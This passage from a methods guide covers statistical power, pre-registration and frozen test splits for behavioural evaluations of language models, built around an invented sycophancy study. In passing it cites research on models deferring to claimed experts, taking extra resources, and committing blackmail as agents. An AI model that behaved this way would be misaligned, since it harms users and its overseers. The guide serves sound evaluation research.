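The evaluator has to supply δ and s. The natural choice for δ is the smallest effect that would matter. Real effects may be small. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for influences on models' decisions that the models did not mention, reports 52 biases with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 0.20, detecting an effect that size would take about 272 scenarios.

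Earlier data or a pilot study can provide an estimate of s, but a small pilot gives only a rough one. If the invented study were the pilot, a 95% interval for s would run from 0.14 to 0.34 (assuming normally distributed differences), and the number of scenarios needed to detect 0.10 could be anywhere from 16 to 89. Planning with a value from the upper half of the interval for s is safer.

The calculation must also count tasks rather than repeated runs of the same task. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models editing code, a pilot suggested 55 pairs of scores per model. The researchers ran 36 tasks 13 times each, which gave 468 pairs. They acknowledge that the study's power depends on the 36 tasks, a number they had not set by calculation. For one model, the minimum detectable effect at the task level was 34.9 points,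 so the study could neither establish nor rule out an observed effect of 27.6 points.

### Reading a result after the study

A non-significant result from a study with low power is not evidence that the feature has no effect. In *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories differ between models, one difference was 0.009 on 172 items, but the design could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. Detecting 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many items. The 95% interval, from −0.014 to 0.033, shows this uncertainty more directly. The minimum detectable effect is also not an upper limit on the true effect, as *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of conversational memory, notes about its own null results.

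Some researchers calculate power afterwards from the effect they observed. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for a pooled difference of 12.8 points. This figure adds no information beyond the p-value, because a larger observed effect yields both a smaller p-value and a higher calculated power.

### How much power evaluations have had

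Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, showed that researchers in language processing had largely ignored statistical power. On the 1,725-item paraphrase test in GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.6 points on that test. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power.

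They also recommended calculating power by simulation, which works where simple formulas don't and is particularly useful when rates are near 0 or 1. For a study like the invented one, the evaluator would have a computer draw a true effect for each scenario from a distribution with the assumed mean and spread, draw 20 random responses per version, and run the planned test. The computer would repeat this several thousand times, and the power is the share of simulated studies with a significant result in the right direction. Chandrahas's library, evalci, includes a simpler simulation with a setting for how strongly the two sets of results are linked.

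Later work has found similar problems in evaluations of language models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight safety test sets to detect a halving of the rate of harmful responses from an assumed 1%. Power ranged from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100, and a two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80%. At a rate of 8%, half of the sets had enough power. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines audits of the brands that chatbots recommend. It calculates that a comparison based on five repetitions of a question, the number used in several published audits, had only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting even a large effect.

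Kaplan reports that with 30 questions about taking extra resources, he could reliably detect changes of about 3 percentage points when the model nearly always behaved well, but only changes of 6.5 to 11 points in noisier conditions. Detecting a 5-point change in those noisier conditions would take 50 to 140 questions. He calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

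### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose the professor's title raises the true rate by 0.05. With 12 scenarios and a standard error of 0.057, an estimate must be at least 0.11 from zero (1.96 standard errors) to be significant, so every significant estimate is more than twice the size of the true effect. About 14% of such studies would reach significance, and the significant estimates would average about 0.14 in size, nearly three times the true effect. About one in 60 of them would have the wrong sign. With 126 scenarios, 80% of studies would reach significance, and the significant estimates would average 0.056.

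If the true effect were 0.05, the invented study could still have produced its estimate of 0.15 by chance. The evaluator can't tell from the 12 scenarios whether this happened, but the interval of 0.02 to 0.28 includes 0.05. A reader who sees only the significant studies will overestimate the effect, even if every study was conducted honestly.

Kaplan saw an effect shrink in this way. In a preliminary run with few questions, training on harmful advice lowered a model's score on taking extra resources by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. He chose that behaviour for further study partly because the drop was large. On newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. The first interval included 12, so chance alone could explain the change, but choosing an effect because its first estimate was large makes shrinkage likely.

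Critics often go further and treat a significant result from a small study as a probable fluke. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* argues that this view has little theoretical support. If there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive is 5% whatever the power. The share of significant results that are false does rise as power falls, but calculating it means guessing how many of the tested effects are real. If half are, the share is about 6% at 80% power and 26% at 14% power. No such guess is needed to show that when an effect is real and power is low, significant results tend to exaggerate it.

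### Scenarios that repeat one another

A model can write 126 scenarios in minutes, but many of them may be near-duplicates, such as the same astronomy question about different planets. The power calculation assumes 126 independent scenarios. If they come in families of m scenarios, and the differences within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is approximately

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

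The denominator is the design effect. Suppose the 126 scenarios are 21 ideas with six variations each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3.5 and the effective number of scenarios is 36. The minimum detectable effect is about 0.09 instead of 0.05. Adding more variations of the same ideas would help little, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of ideas divided by ρ, which is 42 here.

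An evaluator who has recorded which family each scenario belongs to can estimate the design effect by dividing the standard error over families by the standard error over scenarios and squaring the result. In the earlier example, where the 12 invented scenarios came from four templates, the standard error was 0.057 over scenarios and 0.104 over families. The design effect is therefore 3.3, and the effective number of scenarios is 3.6.

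Similar wording is only a rough guide to ρ, which depends on how closely the differences resemble one another. Kaplan used the same six wordings of each question throughout, yet the design effect was 0.9 for two copies of a model that behaved almost identically and 3.0 for two that behaved very differently. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the design effect from one contrast applies to another.

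If a model wrote the scenarios without templates, someone who hasn't seen the results can group those that test essentially the same thing. The evaluator can then calculate the interval with both a strict and a loose grouping, and see whether the conclusion depends on the choice. It is better to prevent the duplication by giving the model a list of distinct topics and asking for one scenario on each. If the evaluator has no reliable estimate of ρ when planning a study, the cautious choice is to set it to 1 and count each family as a single scenario.

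## What to fix in writing before collecting responses

By this point, the evaluator has made many decisions, such as which scenarios to use, how many responses to collect and which test to treat as primary. Most have several defensible answers, and an evaluator who chooses after reading the responses may unknowingly favour the ones that make the result look better. A pre-registration records these decisions beforehand in a dated document that the evaluator can't alter later, so readers can compare it with the finished study.

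Medical researchers registered their trials long before psychologists took up the practice. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) made an early case for registration in language research. They searched the field's main archive of papers and found only four that mentioned the practice, two of which shared their own registration. In 2026, Vaccaro presented a registration template for experiments with AI agents at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

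### What counts as a pre-registration

In a registered report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the study begins. If they accept it, the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers can catch a design flaw before the researchers collect any responses. A pre-registration involves no reviewers and no promise of publication.

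A private analysis plan, such as a file on the evaluator's own computer, reminds the evaluator what they intended, but outsiders can't check when it was written. With a confidential registration, as van Miltenburg and colleagues explain, researchers can keep the plan private until the study is finished, and the time stamp still shows when they filed it.

Releasing the code doesn't replace registration either. Vaccaro distinguishes reproducibility (the same procedure gives the same numbers) from credibility (the numbers reflect something real). Suppose an evaluator tries 15 wordings of the professor's claim and publishes the code for the one with the largest effect. Anyone can rerun that code and find the same effect, but they won't see that the evaluator tried 14 other wordings.

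### The fields and the reasons for them

The table is based on the components of Vaccaro's template, filled in briefly for the invented study.

| Field | Entry (invented study) |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model gives up correct answers more often when the user claims to be a professor |
| Estimand | The mean of B − A over all factual questions that meet the attached eligibility rule |
| Scenarios | Both versions of all 12 attached in full, with their families |
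| Model and dates | example-model-2026-06-01, through the developer's interface, on 14 September 2026 |
| Prompts | Attached word for word; no system prompt |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, at most 500 tokens, a fresh conversation for each response, versions in random order |
| Grader | grader-model-2026-05-01 with the attached prompt; it receives the question, the correct answer and the final reply |
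| Refusals and empty outputs | One retry for an empty output; after that, both count as not giving up the answer; totals reported for each version |
| Number | 12 scenarios, 20 responses per version, 480 in all |
| Primary analysis | Mean scenario difference with a 95% t interval; Wilcoxon signed-rank test as a check |
| Decision rule | The position of the interval relative to zero and to a margin of 0.05 determines the conclusion |
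| Pilot history | Six wordings of the claim tried on four other scenarios; two dropped because they sounded more formal |

The hypothesis needs a direction. Without one, the evaluator could explain a rise as deference to experts and a fall as suspicion of people who boast about their titles, and claim success either way. The interval can still be two-sided, so that a fall would count as evidence against the prediction.

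Stating the estimand determines which interval to report with the claim. In the invented study, the interval is 0.08 to 0.22 for these 12 scenarios alone and 0.02 to 0.28 for scenarios of this kind. An evaluator who hadn't committed to either target might report the narrower interval and still write about professors in general. Attaching the scenarios guards against dropping some of them after seeing the results. If the evaluator found reasons to drop scenarios 7 and 11, where the rate fell, the mean difference would rise from 0.15 to 0.21.

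Vaccaro asks for the model's exact version and the date of access, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. For a model with downloadable weights, she asks for the exact checkpoint and any reduction in numerical precision. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the developer's interface. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

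The registration should include the exact prompts, since small changes in wording or formatting can change the responses. It should also list the sampling settings, including the temperature, length limits and number of retries. Vaccaro warns that researchers can produce an expected difference by giving one condition more tokens or attempts than another. If a model can reason before answering, the evaluator also has to record whether reasoning is on.

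When a model does the grading, the evaluator registers the model's version, the grading prompt, and how disagreements between graders will be handled. Blandfort and Pawar used one fixed model to grade open-ended responses and a second to grade the first model's own responses, so that no model graded itself.

The rule for counting refusals and empty outputs can change a rate substantially. Suppose that, of 20 responses to one version, 10 abandon the answer, 6 keep it and 4 are empty. The behaviour rate is 0.50 if the empty ones count as keeping the answer, 0.63 if the evaluator excludes them and 0.70 if they count as abandoning it. If empty outputs are more common in one version, this choice alone can create a difference between the versions. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, also recommend registering the share of unusable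 outputs above which the researcher will drop a model.

Fixing the number of scenarios prevents the evaluator from adding more until the result becomes significant. Someone who tests after every 12 scenarios, up to 60, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Naming a primary analysis prevents the evaluator from choosing between a test based on the mean and one based on ranks after seeing which gives a significant result.

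The decision rule sets out in advance which result will support which conclusion. The developer of a registration tool, who is seeking donations for it on the funding site Manifund, reports that evaluators often leave this rule out. He read 29 published case studies from an AI testing scheme in Singapore that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in three of them. He has an interest in finding such gaps, but he has published his reading of each case so that others can check it.

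Pilot history is the least familiar field. Vaccaro asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts isn't misconduct, but a reader should know if the registered prompt had already produced the expected pattern. In the invented entry, the evaluator chose wordings by how they read rather than by how the model responded. Blandfort and Pawar disclose that they had piloted early scripts on one of their nine evaluations, although they used none of the results to choose their methods.

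*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, usefully adds a list of permitted deviations, a check before the run that the items and scoring code work, and a statement of the expected performance. A registration with all these fields could easily grow too long for anyone to compare with the paper. Van Miltenburg and colleagues relay the advice that answers should be short and easy to read but still state exactly what the researchers will do. Long material such as prompts can go into attachments.

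### Registering a claim of no difference

An evaluator who expects a feature to have no effect, and wants to show it, has to choose an equivalence margin before collecting responses. The margin is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the evaluator can claim equivalence. An interval that merely includes zero doesn't show this. If the margin were chosen afterwards, the evaluator could make it slightly wider than the interval they obtained.

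Blandfort and Pawar registered a claim of this kind before they scored their test data. They expected that asking a model about itself would predict the model's own behaviour no better than asking it about AI systems in general, and they set the margin at a difference in correlation of 0.05. That is a fifth of 0.25, the highest average correlation that any method of asking the model had reached on their development data. They point out that a fifth is strict, because medical trials of whether a new treatment is nearly as good as an old one usually allow a loss of about half the old one's effect. Setting the margin this way is still a convention, and it doesn't show that a difference of 0.05 in correlation is unimportant. With behaviour rates, an evaluator can instead choose a margin by considering its consequences. In the invented study, a margin of 0.05 means accepting up to five extra abandoned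 answers per hundred objections.

They also registered a ladder of five conclusions, with the 95% interval determining which one they could state:

1. The two questions work equally well (the interval lies entirely within the margin).
2. Asking about the model itself has no advantage as large as the margin (only the upper end has to be below 0.05).
3. There is no detectable difference, but an advantage larger than the margin remains possible.
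4. Asking about the model itself has a small advantage.
5. It has a substantial advantage.

On the test data, the difference was −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The upper end was below the margin of 0.05 but the lower end was beyond −0.05, so they could rule out an advantage that mattered but could not claim equivalence. They used the same ladder to test whether the most advanced models predicted themselves better than smaller ones, and had registered that any advantage would be below the margin. The estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so they could say only that they had detected no difference. Of their 13 registered claims, nine held exactly, one held in part and three did not hold as registered.

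A ladder for the invented study could look like this:

| 95% interval for the paired contrast (invented study) | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.05 | The title raises the rate by an amount that matters |
| Above zero, starting at or below 0.05 and ending above it | The title raises the rate, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| Entirely between −0.05 and 0.05 | The title makes no difference that matters |
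| Includes zero and extends above 0.05 | The study can't rule out an increase that matters |
| Includes zero, extends below −0.05 but not above 0.05 | There is no increase that matters; a decrease is possible |
| Entirely below zero and extending below −0.05 | The title lowers the rate, contrary to the hypothesis |

The interval of 0.02 to 0.28 puts the study in the second row. With 12 scenarios, the evaluator could hardly have shown equivalence, because an interval about 0.25 wide doesn't fit into a range of 0.10. If the true difference is zero, the number of scenarios that gives an 80% chance of fitting the interval inside the margin m is

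n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × s² / m²

The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 of the ordinary power calculation because the estimate can now be too high or too low. With s² at 0.0391 and a margin of 0.05, the study would need about 165 scenarios.

### Null and positive controls

A study may find no difference because none exists or because its method doesn't work. Two kinds of control help to distinguish these cases. A null control compares conditions whose true difference is zero, so a method that keeps finding differences there is faulty. A positive control includes a change known to be real, which a working method should detect.

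Kaplan used both a null control, which compared each model set-up with itself, and a positive control, which used copies trained on harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the copy trained only on harmful advice declined extra resources 12 percentage points less often than the baseline copy (95% interval 8 to 17), so the method could detect a change of that size.

He also varied the share of the training advice that was harmful. With the model's reasoning switched off, the drop was about 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 at half, 30 at three quarters and 43 at 100%. With reasoning on, there was no detectable drop up to three quarters, and the drop reached about 9 points at 90%. An evaluator who tested only the highest share would have known that the method worked, but not how much harmful training it took to produce a visible change, or how much that depended on reasoning.

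Where Kaplan found no change, he reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. He uses 90% because he tests each side separately at the 5% level, whereas Blandfort and Pawar used the stricter 95%. For the copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice, with reasoning on, the 95% interval was −3.2 to 1.4 points, which implies a range of about 3 points either way. He compares these ranges with a reference of 5 points but acknowledges that he did not fix it before the measurements. Readers can still apply their own margin because he reports the ranges.

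In the invented study, the null control could be a second set of responses to version A. For the positive control, the evaluator could add a system prompt to version B telling the model to accept any correction from a professor. The two controls would double the number of responses to 960. The evaluator should also register what happens if a control fails. For instance, if the instruction doesn't raise the rate, the evaluator will report that the method failed and draw no conclusion about the title. Passing the positive control would give only limited assurance that the method works, because a direct order may produce blunt concessions that are easier to grade than the hedged ones a title produces.

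### Proving the date

Anyone can type a date at the top of a document, so evidence of the plan's date has to come from someone else. The simplest way to get it is to file the plan with the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which both timestamp submissions.

Programmers often prefer to commit the plan to a public code repository. A commit's date is weak evidence of when the plan was written, because it comes from the author's computer and the author can set it or rewrite the history. A copy held by an independent archive fixes this. For example, Software Heritage, an organisation that preserves public source code, archived the protocol for *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how small models learn to combine operations.

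A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one space in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. An evaluator can publish the hash first and the plan later, which helps if the scenarios have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them. The hash alone doesn't show when it was made, so the evaluator can have an independent authority sign it with the time, or use OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain.

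Such an anchor shows only that the file existed by the time of the block. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that for three steps of the study, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the researchers' own logs are the only evidence that those plans were written first. A delay this short hardly matters in a drug trial, but an evaluator could collect all 480 responses of the invented study in that time, so it is best to wait for the anchor before sending the first prompt.

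None of these methods proves that the evaluator hadn't already run the study or that they filed only one plan. Someone could privately register 20 features, each with its own hypothesis, and reveal only the one that worked. The developer on Manifund says his tool, PRML, shows that the criteria came first, but not that the result is correct. It also can't yet tie a registered plan to evidence from the run that followed, which he calls its main technical gap.

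A dated plan doesn't show that the researchers followed it, either. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* reports a plan to look at no outcomes until all 60 training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it ended. The researchers saw outcomes before they corrected a file that the verdict relied on, which gave a denominator as 1,224 instead of 2,448. They report making no change to the scientific protocol in response to the outcomes, and they disclose that the intended protection was lost.

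### Plans with stages

Some decisions depend on data the evaluator doesn't have yet. If the model never abandons its answer in a scenario, or always does, the evaluator can learn little from that scenario. Vaccaro allows for this with a staged registration, in which researchers write the rule for the next stage in advance. In her example, if pilot accuracy is below 20%, they add 500 tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they take harder items from a backup set.

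For the invented study, the evaluator could collect 20 pilot responses to version A of each scenario. If a scenario's rate is 0 or 1, the evaluator would replace it with the next one on a reserve list. This rule uses only version A, so it can't favour scenarios in which the title has an effect. The evaluator then has to collect fresh responses for the study. Suppose the rule removed scenarios with a rate of 0.9 or more. A scenario with a true rate of 0.9 would be kept only if its pilot rate happened to fall below 0.9, so reusing the pilot responses would make version A's rate look lower than it is and the difference look larger. Replacing scenarios also narrows the estimand to situations where the model's behaviour isn't certain, and the evaluator should state this in the registration.

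In the protocol by Carro and colleagues, evaluators register before they run any pilots, then record every adjustment and explain it in the final report. Vaccaro lets researchers run pilots first and disclose them. Registering before the pilots leaves a fuller record, but a plan registered after them is less likely to need changes. Carro and colleagues also let evaluators adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the full data, but any analysis changed at that point is exploratory.

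People who build predictive models have a similar problem, because they usually can't say which method they will use until they have tried several. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) divides the registration into two phases. Before any training, researchers record the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. After training, but before they open the test data, they record the chosen method and how they trained it.

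The early phase matters because the definition of the problem can decide the result. Hofman and colleagues give an example about sharing on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts are shared that often, but a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both might publish the first as a success.

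The team watched six doctoral students use the form on a practice problem. Jessica Hullman, one of the team, describes the trial in a blog post, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*. Several students needed reminders to be specific about measures and data transformations. Although the researchers had just explained the purpose of registration, half the students, when asked what they would have done if the test result had disappointed them, described steps that could have invalidated it, such as retuning the model and testing again. Hullman concludes that registration remains an honour system.

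A behavioural evaluation can use the same two phases. The evaluator first registers the hypothesis, the estimand and the definition of the behaviour. They then try out prompts and graders on practice scenarios, and register the final versions before collecting any responses to the evaluation scenarios.

### Objections

John Horton and colleagues, who use language models as simulated people in economic experiments, argued in 2023 that registration suits studies that are expensive to run. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro argues that inexpensive experiments do need registration, because they lack the high costs that stop researchers from running a study with human participants 50 times. She compares them to reviews that pool published studies, which researchers now commonly register although reanalysis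 costs little.

Horton and colleagues are right that a sceptic can repeat an inexpensive experiment at little cost. But as Thomas and colleagues observe, rerunning the reported set-up on the same model may well give the same result, even if the researcher picked that set-up for its result. To check for this, the sceptic would have to write new scenarios and wordings, which a reviewer with a deadline seldom does.

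Low costs also make it easy to run the study, keep what worked and register it afterwards. Vaccaro has researchers confirm that they have not begun collecting data and describe their pilots. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, though the record makes lying riskier. Thomas and colleagues offer a stronger safeguard for studies that use a model to label data. The researcher registers the complete procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released after registration. Because that model didn't exist at registration, the researcher can't have tried the procedure on it beforehand.

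They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the right answer was always no. In the other, models judged which of two days of someone's eating had fewer calories, and they should have chosen the later day half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model about 73% of the time on each task. In the preregistered part, seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on the first new model.

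The figure for the calorie task is less impressive than it seems. The team counted a false effect whenever the later day won at least 53 of 100 comparisons. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, and if the next model also guessed at random, it would miss the threshold about 69% of the time. The team deliberately chose a low threshold and also checked others. The method also can't help an evaluator who wants to know how one existing model behaves, because the next model is a different subject.

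Registering a design stops the evaluator from choosing it for its result, but doesn't make it more representative. Any single design may still be arbitrary, and results can depend heavily on the design, as they did in Vaccaro's anchoring simulation. An evaluator who wants to make a broader claim can register a set of designs, such as three models with four wordings each, along with the rule for combining them, and then report all 12 results.

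Registration allows evaluators to explore their data, and they can register a second study to test an idea that the first one suggested. Some researchers still fear that it would discourage discovery. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, statisticians quoted by van Miltenburg and colleagues, say that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. An evaluator who is only looking for unexpected behaviour has little to register. The more serious limit is that a registered plan can still be a bad one. For example, if version B sounds more confident than version A, registering the pair doesn't remove that difference.

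### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists turned to registration after many of their results failed to replicate. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated published studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repetitions, compared with 97% of the originals.

Registered reports provide evidence for fixing plans in advance. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 of them with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap probably arises because journals promise to publish registered reports whatever the results, while researchers often leave other negative results unpublished. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, so the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis.

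Pre-registration without that promise has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies without pre-registration. They expected the pre-registered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The pre-registered studies did include power calculations more often and typically had larger samples. Vaccaro cites this comparison, along with Scheel's, as evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but Van den Akker's results don't support that claim. She also cites an older comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) that does support it, in which the median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.16 in pre-registered studies and 0.36 in others.

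None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to register or not, so careful researchers may simply have been more likely to register. The contrast between registered reports and ordinary pre-registration still suggests two easy steps an evaluator can add. The evaluator can ask someone outside the project to criticise the plan before it is filed, and can commit in the registration to publishing the result whichever row of the ladder it falls on.

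## Test scenarios that are set aside and scored once

Few evaluators can write a good registration without seeing any responses. The model may answer in an unexpected form, the grader may misread it, or the professor's claim may sound absurd in half the scenarios. The evaluator can find such faults on a development split, which is a set of scenarios for trying out and revising prompts, graders and hypotheses. The main claims then rest on a frozen test split, a second set that the evaluator puts aside at the start and scores once, after fixing everything else. The sequence is:

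1. Group the scenarios into families and randomly assign whole families to one split or the other.
2. Collect responses to the development scenarios and revise anything, as often as necessary.
3. Freeze every setting and claim in a registration.
4. Collect and score responses to the test scenarios once.
5. Report the outcome of every registered claim, whatever it is.

The evaluator shouldn't run the test scenarios early, even to see if they work, because seeing only a few responses can influence the grading rules. The evaluator can use development responses to check the grader against human labels before the freeze.

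### Why the best of ten wordings looks effective

In the invented registration, the evaluator tried wordings on four other scenarios, so the main 12 were not used to choose the wording. If the evaluator had instead tried ten wordings of the professor's claim on the main 12 and kept the one with the largest mean difference, those 12 scenarios would have become a development split.

Each mean difference has a standard error of 0.057. If none of the wordings changes the rate on average, the ten estimates scatter around zero and the largest will probably be well above it. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning wording is therefore expected to show a difference of

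1.54 × 0.057 = 0.088

although its true average effect is zero. The best of two such wordings would show about 0.032, and the best of 100 about 0.143, almost as much as the 0.15 in the invented study.

These figures assume independent tries. When wordings are tested on the same scenarios, and perhaps compared with the same version A responses, their estimates tend to err in the same direction, so picking the best raises the estimate less. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten would show about 0.062.

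Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the ten wordings raise the rate by 0.10 on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.03. The wording with the largest measured effect is expected to show an increase of about 0.20, but its true effect will be about 0.12. That is slightly above average, but an evaluator who publishes 0.20 will overstate the effect by two thirds.

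A claim about the chosen wording needs to be tested on new scenarios, here the 32 that the power calculation requires for an effect of 0.10. Any luck that helped the wording win came from the 12 development scenarios and the responses to them. If the wording has no average effect, its expected difference on the 32 new scenarios is therefore zero, however many wordings it beat. Including the 12 development scenarios would add precision, but a wording with no average effect would then have an expected difference of 0.024 across all 44.

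The same inflation occurs when an evaluator tries several grading prompts or rules for excluding responses and keeps whichever gives the clearest result.

### Near-copies on both sides of the divide

New scenarios protect against this luck only if they differ substantially from the development scenarios. Suppose each test scenario is instead a near-copy, such as the same astronomy question about a different planet, and the professor's title has the same effect in both versions. In the invented study, about 57% of the variance in the scenario differences was real variation between scenarios, and the rest was noise in the responses. The useless wording showed 0.088 on the development split. Fresh responses remove the part of that figure due to noise, but near-copies keep the part due to the choice of scenarios, so the wording is expected to show about 0.050 on the test split. Writing more copies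 of each scenario would only narrow the interval around this false effect.

This is why the evaluator assigns whole families, the same groups that the bootstrap redraws together. Kong and Li took this precaution when they trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal state whether a piece of evidence bore on a causal question. Their 144 development prompts came from 18 study scenarios. Whenever they fitted the classifier on some of these prompts and checked it on the rest, they kept all prompts from the same scenario together. Each of their 49 test pairs used a different study setting, and they fixed the classifier's main setting before scoring any of the pairs.

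Development and test prompts still involved the same nine types of diagnostic evidence, so the classifier might have learned patterns specific to each type. Kong and Li therefore refitted it nine times for one of their models, leaving out one type each time and testing only on that type. The refitted classifiers labelled both prompts correctly in 21 of the 49 pairs, the same number as before, including at least one pair of each type.

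An evaluator has to decide which of these claims to test. Randomly choosing which families to set aside shows whether a result extends to new families of the same kinds. Setting aside a whole subject, such as all the medical scenarios, shows whether it extends to a subject that had no influence on the design. If the effect disappears in the medical scenarios, the evaluator can't tell whether the development result was inflated or the model behaves differently in medicine.

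Studies whose evaluations share source material need to split it the same way for each evaluation. Blandfort and Pawar built three of their evaluations, on knowledge, sycophancy and cheating for points, from the same 57 exam subjects. For all three, they put the same 34 subjects in the development split and the other 23 in the test split. Otherwise, questions reserved for one test could have influenced the design of another.

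### Whether a behavioural experiment has anything to hold out

Researchers who train models have long held back some data to test the models on. Vaccaro argues that behavioural experiments lack this safeguard because "there is no 'test set' to hold out when the experiment is the evaluation". In these experiments, researchers aren't training a model, they write the prompts for one study, and the field has no standard procedure for those prompts.

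An evaluator who revises wordings and graders after reading responses is fitting the experiment to those responses. The revisions can fit chance patterns, just as training can. Scenarios can be divided as easily as exam questions, with some used for revision and the rest set aside and scored once.

Her argument is stronger for an experiment built around a single situation, such as one negotiation game, because there are no other scenarios to set aside. Fresh responses to the same game would remove the luck in the first set but couldn't show whether the effect depends on a quirk of the game. The evaluator could write variants of the game, or use the method of Thomas and colleagues and wait for the next model.

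A split also can't correct a flaw that affects both halves equally, such as version B always sounding more confident than version A. If the evaluator tried five models and kept the one that deferred most to professors, the test split gives a fair estimate for that model but no information about the other four.

A study doesn't need a split if the evaluator fixed everything before anyone saw a response, including responses that other people collected. All the scenarios are then confirmatory, and setting some aside would waste them. An evaluator who borrows scenarios from a published study and designs a hypothesis around its results has already used those scenarios for development.

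### The cost of splitting a small set

Dividing the 12 invented scenarios in half would leave six for the test. The standard error would rise from 0.057 to 0.081, and if the six gave the same mean difference of 0.15, the t interval would run from −0.06 to 0.36, which includes zero. The split would guard against selection but make the claim much harder to establish.

Writing more scenarios is usually better. If that isn't possible, the development split can be very small as long as the evaluator uses it only to find faults. Three or four rough scenarios are enough to reveal that the grader misreads a common kind of reply. Choosing the most effective wording takes far more scenarios. With 12 scenarios and independent estimates, the difference between two wordings has a standard error of about 0.08, so the choice between them would be mostly luck. An evaluator with few scenarios should choose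 the wording by reading the candidates.

Cross-fitting is a compromise that uses every scenario both to choose a wording and to measure its effect. The evaluator picks the best of the ten wordings on six scenarios and measures its effect on the other six, then swaps the halves and averages the two measurements. If no wording has an effect, the expected average is zero. However, the halves may pick different wordings, in which case the average describes the method of picking rather than any particular wording. Cross-fitting also requires a mechanical rule for the choice, since a person who has read all the responses can't disregard half of them when choosing.

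### Thirteen claims and one scoring

Blandfort and Pawar used a frozen test split in their study of whether models can predict their own behaviour. They ran nine evaluations on twelve models, counting three models twice because they ran them both with and without reasoning. They compared 15 ways of predicting how often a model would show a behaviour under each condition, such as asking the model or averaging the measured rates of other models.

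Most of these methods could use several prompts or settings. The researchers chose one setting per method for each evaluation, using the development split and only the six smaller models. They then applied the same settings to the frontier models, so that no setting favoured those models.

After the last development run, the researchers wrote down 13 claims, each with a predicted direction, numerical limits and the wording they would publish if it failed. They set the limits by applying fixed rules to the development results. For example, where they expected a correlation to stay low, they allowed it to be up to 0.10 above its development value. They then scored the test split once.

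The claims cover eight of the nine evaluations. The ninth, on blackmail and similar misconduct by AI agents, had no development split, so it used the settings chosen most often for the others. The table gives all 13 outcomes. Unless marked otherwise, its numbers are correlations between predicted and measured rates, or differences between such correlations.

| Claim | Registered expectation | Result on the test split | Outcome |
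|---|---|---|---|
| Given only a description, models predict their own behaviour weakly | At most 0.17 when asked directly and 0.26 in any form | 0.03 when asked directly, 0.22 at best | Held |
| More information improves the predictions | Gains above zero, correlation below 0.5 | Gains of 0.16 from the model's past rates and 0.22 from the exact test questions; correlation 0.25 | Held |
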